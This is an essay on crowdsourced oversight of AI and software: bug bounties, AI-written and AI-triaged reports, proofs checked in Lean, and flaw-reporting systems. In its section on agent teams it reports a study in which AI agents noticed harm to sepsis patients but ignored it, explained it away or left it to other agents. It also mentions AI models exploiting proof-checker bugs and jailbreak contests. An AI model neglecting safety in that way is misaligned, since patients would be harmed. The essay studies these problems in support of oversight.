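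A comment under the same post describes a rule at Sherlock, another audit contest platform, that doesn't require a deposit. Contributors get paid only if they have at least two valid bugs and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Someone with two valid reports out of nine qualifies, but two more bad guesses would lower the share to 18% and cost them the whole payment. The rule punishes guessing much more heavily than a $25 deposit would, but someone who finds one excellent bug and nothing else gets no money.

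### Invitation and vetting

GitHub (2026) announced rules in July that give an invited group of researchers higher pay and faster answers. A high-severity flaw earns them $20,000, compared with $5,000 in the public program. To qualify, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. The public program has a signal requirement. GitHub said newcomers below it would get up to four submissions, but HackerOne's rules now allow three.

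The lower public rates work a little like an entry fee, though nobody pays it in advance. A researcher who qualifies with two high-severity findings earns $30,000 less for them than an invited researcher would. One who qualifies with seven low-severity findings gives up only $5,250, because each pays $250 at the public rate and $1,000 at the invited rate. Newcomers may therefore find it easiest to qualify by reporting minor flaws, although GitHub says it wants better reports, not more of them.

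Organisers can also vet people by expertise, as Anthropic did when it chose 405 of 800 applicants for its first classifier bounty. This suits work with dangerous biological information better than vetting by bug-hunting score, because it can admit experts with no record on a bounty platform. Organisers have to review applications, but only once per person. A closed program, however, misses talented people whose applications look unimpressive.

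### Why good writing no longer helps

Before language models, a clear and detailed report suggested that somebody had worked on it. Suppose 15% of reports are valid, and 80% of valid reports and 20% of invalid ones are well written. A well-written report then has a 41% chance of being valid. If AI tools make 95% of both groups well written, that chance falls to 15%, the same as for reports overall.

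A bad report can take more work to reject when it is polished, as curl's maintainers found with the fabricated WebSocket report. Sophos received a report so vivid that engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce and fix a flaw that did not exist.

Reviewers can't simply reverse the test and reject anything that reads like AI. Stenberg pointed out that people who don't speak fluent English may use AI to translate a real finding. Going by the account in *High-Quality Chaos*, such a rule would turn away almost every report at curl, good or bad. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for software related to WordPress, says in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that about 66% of the reports it received came from researchers who said they had used AI. Cantina could punish many people for useful work if it applied its rule against AI-generated reports literally.

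Length is no better as a sign of effort. *curl on OSS-Scanner* complains that AI-written reports are excessively long however simple the problem is.

### Letting AI close reports

AI triage at least looks at what a report claims. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne's agents now close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action, and process close to 50% of all submissions. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne received 130% more submissions than a year earlier. In October, its reviewers and agents moved about 2.4 times as many reports through triage as a year earlier, and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. HackerOne had also hired more people and changed its submission rules, so these figures can't show how much time the agents saved.

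Lee, who runs triage at HackerOne, says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but doesn't give a false rejection rate. Overall accuracy can hide false rejections. If 98% of the reports in a group deserve closing, software that closes all of them is 98% accurate but rejects every valid report. Wordfence also uses several AI agents for triage, after a 453% rise in submissions since October 2025, and gives no error rates.

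Even a small error rate matters at this scale. If agents had closed half of HackerOne's March submissions and 1% of those closures were wrong, they would have rejected about 235 valid reports that month, or 2% of all valid reports. HackerOne could estimate the real error rate by checking a random sample of closed reports, and competition organisers could do the same for their model judges' decisions. With a sample of 1,000 reports and an error rate near 1%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

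Contributors can get a human review by commenting on a closed report, and programs can reopen closed reports themselves. This corrects some mistakes, but counting appeals is a poor way to measure how many mistakes occur, because a discouraged newcomer may never comment. Appeals also become less useful if people have AI agents contest every rejection, since analysts would then have to read the reports that the filter was meant to remove.

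### When the sender and the screener use the same model

An AI screener catches a smaller share of false reports when the contributor has already checked them with a similar model. Suppose a contributor's model checks each possible flaw before reporting it, and wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones. A screener with the same error rate would catch 90% of the false reports that get through if its mistakes were independent of the first model's, but none if it made exactly the same mistakes.

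Some overlap is likely, because a few companies make most of the leading models. The CyberSec Guru lists Anthropic among HackerOne's AI partners, and Wordfence says it combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Using several models should help, but models from different companies can share mistakes, as the audit of jailbreak judges showed.

Anthropic's scan of curl reported 45 vulnerabilities, but curl's developers accepted only five. A screener using the same model and the same definition of a vulnerability would probably have passed most of the other 40.

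Shared blind spots can also cause false rejections. If a person finds a flaw that current models don't recognise, an AI screener may fail to detect it and close the report. Such a report is especially valuable because the company's own AI tools would probably have missed the flaw too.

Running the contributor's proof avoids some of these errors, and Sophos recommends running it automatically on a clean copy of the product before a person looks at the report. But the proof has to act on the real product. The reader who commented on Cohen's post had seen chatbots produce Python "simulations" of attacks instead, which were hard to follow or disprove.

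Sophos also suggests planting decoys, fake flaws that look plausible but that careful researchers would not report. A contributor who reports one has probably not tested it. To test its screening agents, a platform could resubmit old reports of real flaws under new names, including flaws that AI tools had missed, and count how many the agents close.

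## What can be handed to a large crowd

Overseeing an AI system involves finding problems, confirming that they are real, judging how much they matter, and acting on them. Strangers can do much more of some of these tasks than of others, and who has to check their work also depends on the task.

| Task | What strangers can do | Who bears the cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding problems | Almost all of it | Whoever receives the reports |
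| Confirming them | Rerun the evidence, if they have access to the system | Anyone with a computer for open-source software, but mostly the developer for a closed model |
| Judging importance | Give opinions and challenge a verdict | The maintainers, the developer or a paid panel |
| Acting on them | Write a fix for open-source software, but not retrain a closed model | The maintainers or the developer, who must make sure the fix works |

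If a crowd only finds problems, it can overload the people who do the remaining work. Bressers (2026) points out in *Dear Open Source Developers* that in open-source software, many of these people are unpaid volunteers. A crowd is more useful if its members also confirm their findings before sending them to the organisers.

### Twenty-two million answers from strangers

The strongest evidence that this can work comes from mathematics. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched a project, open to anyone, to answer 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) reports that more than fifty people from different countries and professions took part, and that they had every answer by 14 April 2025.

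The questions were about operations that combine two things into one. An operation is commutative if the order doesn't matter and associative if the grouping doesn't matter. Rock, paper, scissors shows that a commutative operation doesn't have to be associative. Suppose the operation picks the winner of two throws, which is the same in either order. If rock plays paper and the winner plays scissors, scissors wins. But if paper plays scissors and the winner plays rock, rock wins. The project took 4,694 laws like these and asked, for every pair, whether each law implies the other.

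A full-time reviewer spending one minute on each answer would need more than 180 years to read them all, so the project could not rely on human moderators as earlier open collaborations in mathematics, called Polymath projects, had done. Contributors instead had to submit their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Organisers posted tasks, a contributor claimed one by leaving a comment, and software stopped anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When a proof arrived, a computer rebuilt the whole project with the proof included and ran extra checks for ways of cheating Lean. A maintainer also reviewed the code.

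The contributors therefore didn't need to know or trust each other. People without graduate training in mathematics could take part, because Lean would reject a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. The check was also necessary, since many of the informal proofs contained real errors.

Most answers followed from others. For example, if law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. The project therefore had to prove only 10,657 implications directly and refute 586,925, together less than 3% of the total. A search through examples with at most four elements refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications, but the hardest one took several months and about 4,000 lines of code to refute.

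Maintainers still had to review the definitions and statements, because Lean only checks that a proof establishes its statement and would accept a correct proof of the wrong one. They also created tasks, trained newcomers, helped people who got stuck, and repaired the project's scripts. Nobody had formally verified these scripts, some of which ran the checks while others derived the remaining 97% of the answers. Bolan and colleagues advise organisers to appoint maintainers before inviting contributors, because their own small team made early design choices that were hard to undo.

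Tao and the other organisers had also picked a problem that suited a crowd, because it split into small independent pieces and required little advanced mathematics. They could measure progress by the number of questions still open, which was exactly what they wanted to reduce. Few problems in AI safety have all of these features.

### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the 17-million-line Lean proof with the company's AI model, Claude. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

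Nobody had to follow the argument to do this. The only mathematical judgement people had to make was whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That was easy to confirm, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had carefully vetted it.

The remaining work was mechanical, and volunteers shared it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in Mathlib and not a slightly different one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) published a table of such checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. One checker checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code,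 a tool from the company that had produced the proof. Anybody can repeat them with other software, so this hardly matters here, though it would be a conflict of interest in most reviews.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models found a series of them in Lean and similar systems in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner has seen this only when somebody asked an AI to do it. Programmers responded by writing more checkers, 36 of which now appear in one public comparison. Some of the new checkers come with a proof of their own reliability, and two of these also accepted Alpöge's proof.

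Confirming the statement isn't always this easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the attempt is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³), but it compiles without an error. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and the code for around 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

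Some statements are also very long. To be sure that a recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly, a person would have to check about 5,600 lines, which contain all the relevant definitions. In November the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest parts.

### Why "this model is safe" is not a theorem

People don't agree on what makes an AI model safe, whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, even though no one has proved it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a system for reporting flaws in AI models. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and that other people may dispute their categories.

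A computer couldn't check the statement "no reply from this model causes serious harm" by examining replies alone, because the same paragraph about a poison can help a doctor in one conversation and a murderer in another. It could check a narrower statement, such as "this agent never deletes a user's mailbox", but an agent could satisfy that and still send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger. A longer list of forbidden actions would cover more cases, but people would still disagree about what belongs on it.

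Exact numerical standards can still leave the hardest decision open. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. A missed case is fatal in this task. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each comes to an average of $1,445, so no program can meet both standards. A computer can verify this calculation, but somebody has to decide whether to spend more money or miss more cases.

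A crowd can, however, show that a precise safety claim is false. One attack that makes the agent delete a mailbox is enough, just as the operation defined by rock, paper, scissors is enough to refute an implication. But contributors to the Equational Theories Project could also show that an implication was true, with a proof that covered every possible operation. Jailbreak contests have no equivalent of such a proof, so a bounty that nobody wins is only weak evidence that the safety claim is true.

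### Points, secrets and the developer's own tools

People put their effort into what earns points, as the reused templates in jailbreak competitions showed. The Equational Theories Project avoided this problem because its score measured what the project wanted to achieve, but mathematicians have a similar worry about proof checking in general. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to translating all of mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it poorly would waste resources at best and would more likely "do lasting damage".

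Secrecy is a harder problem. A crowd can help find very dangerous flaws, but a small, trusted group has to confirm them because the details can't be made public. The Equational Theories Project worked in the open, so anyone could look at anyone else's contribution, but nobody should publish a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Bressers points out that even with ordinary software flaws, maintainers who keep a fix secret can't use their public testing systems or ask the community to review it, so they lose help when they need it. They can publish minor flaws early, as curl now does, but not the most dangerous findings. Even possessing images of child sexual abuse may be a crime, so FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it.

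Valsorda's argument that maintainers can run AI tools themselves applies even more strongly to AI developers. They can test a model before its release, without its safeguards and with full access to its inner workings.

### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

Another argument against crowds is that each person has less reason to feel responsible for a problem when many others could deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues measured this in AI agents by giving the sepsis task either to a single agent or to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the task into eight parts, and the other eight agents wrote one part each. The researchers repeated this about 30 times for most combinations of model and team design.

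With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less. But stronger models didn't always have larger gaps. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others.

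To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams, and agents that noticed the harm were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In a statistical analysis of all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did, and the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. For the news recommender, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

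Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues relate this to older research on people, including experiments from 1968 in which bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others were present. But their agents differed from a crowd of bounty hunters, who choose what to examine and earn money for finding problems. The agents worked on assigned parts and had been trained to stay within their instructions. Since every agent in a team used the same model, they probably also tended to overlook the same things. The study covers only Claude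 models, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

A large enough crowd can also make up for individual neglect, if its members check independently. Suppose one responsible person would check something 90% of the time. If ten people would each check it 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does is only 65%. With a hundred such people, at least one almost certainly will.

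Having more people doesn't help in the same way once somebody has found the problem. A hundred people may know about a flaw and still do nothing about it if none of them has the duty or the power to fix it. The study is therefore a better warning about how reports are handled than about the search for flaws. It also suggests why the Equational Theories Project could safely divide its work into small parts. A computer rebuilt the whole project for every contribution, and the maintainers were responsible for the result, whereas the agent teams were less likely to test their finished program at all.

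### What outsiders can still add

Outsiders bring methods the organisers lack. No single technique could answer all the questions in the Equational Theories Project, and a later participant contributed a useful theory that the first participants hadn't known about when they started. Some participants had hoped that language models would generate many of the proofs, but older automated theorem provers were much better at it. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a developer that tests its models only with its own AI tools will still miss whatever those tools tend to miss.

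Outsiders can also report things that the developer would prefer not to hear. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a reported vulnerability exists. The Federation of American Scientists has complained that neither the government nor independent researchers can validate developers' internal safety tests, because the companies don't release reproducible evaluations. Government institutes now test some models, so the complaint is partly out of date. But a crowd isn't automatically independent, particularly if its members have to sign the developer's non-disclosure agreement, as in the biology bounties.

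Public records let people check both the contributors and the reviewers. Anyone who doubts Sutherland's table can rerun the checks, and anyone can contest curl's severity ratings, as Stenberg (2026) encourages readers to do in *Scrutinize our assessments*. AI developers are much less open. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, people who find a flaw either email the developer privately, so nobody else sees the report, or announce it on social media. Neither method ensures that the flaw gets fixed.

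### Standard reports, legal protection and shared coordination

In March 2025, 34 researchers and practitioners proposed a better system for reporting flaws in AI (summarised in Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*). Its main parts are a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. They also want developers to pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, which the large companies have done only in part.

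The standard report includes the system involved, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw appears only some of the time, the report should also give its frequency, so that reviewers know roughly how many runs they need to confirm it.

FLARE-AI turns this idea into a working form. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Many omitted details that developers need, such as the exact model version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields for optional detail. The reporter can then select many recipients at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. At its release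 in July 2026, the system was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

The same convenience could create more work for reviewers. If a contributor spends ten minutes writing a false report and 12 companies each spend an hour on it, the report has used up 12 hours of other people's time. A form can include a field for evidence, but somebody still has to check the evidence.

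Legal protection makes it easier to look for problems. A company's terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which researchers often need for testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that companies' existing protections covered security research but not safety research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer says this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

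In January, HackerOne therefore introduced a voluntary "safe harbor" for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if a third party makes a claim against them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model presumably can't authorise tests of that model. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI, for example, chooses the members of its testing network from applicants. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

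**Shared coordination** would help when several models have the same flaw and the finder tells only one developer. The proposed center would also decide how long a sensitive report should stay private. The US government has set up something similar for ordinary software, called Gold Eagle. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes it as a voluntary clearinghouse that collects and validates reports of software flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and helps coordinate fixes. A clearinghouse, unlike a form, can check a report once for everybody. Checking is easier for a software flaw, which can often be confirmed by running code that triggers it, than for a model that occasionally deceives its users.

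| Proposal | Bottleneck it relieves | Adoption in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard report | Missing details, and the need to fill in many forms | A demonstration that reached a few organisations in July |
| Legal protection | Fear of testing a model or reporting a flaw | HackerOne's voluntary framework, open to companies since January |
| Shared coordination | Reports that reach only one of the affected companies, and repeated checking | Gold Eagle for software flaws; only FLARE-AI's incomplete routing for AI behaviour |

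Developers that adopt these measures will need more staff to judge how serious flaws are and to fix them, because none of the measures provides those people. When one report goes to a dozen organisations, each may also assume that another is dealing with it. The agent experiments suggest a precaution that takes little effort: naming one recipient on every shared report as responsible for following it up.
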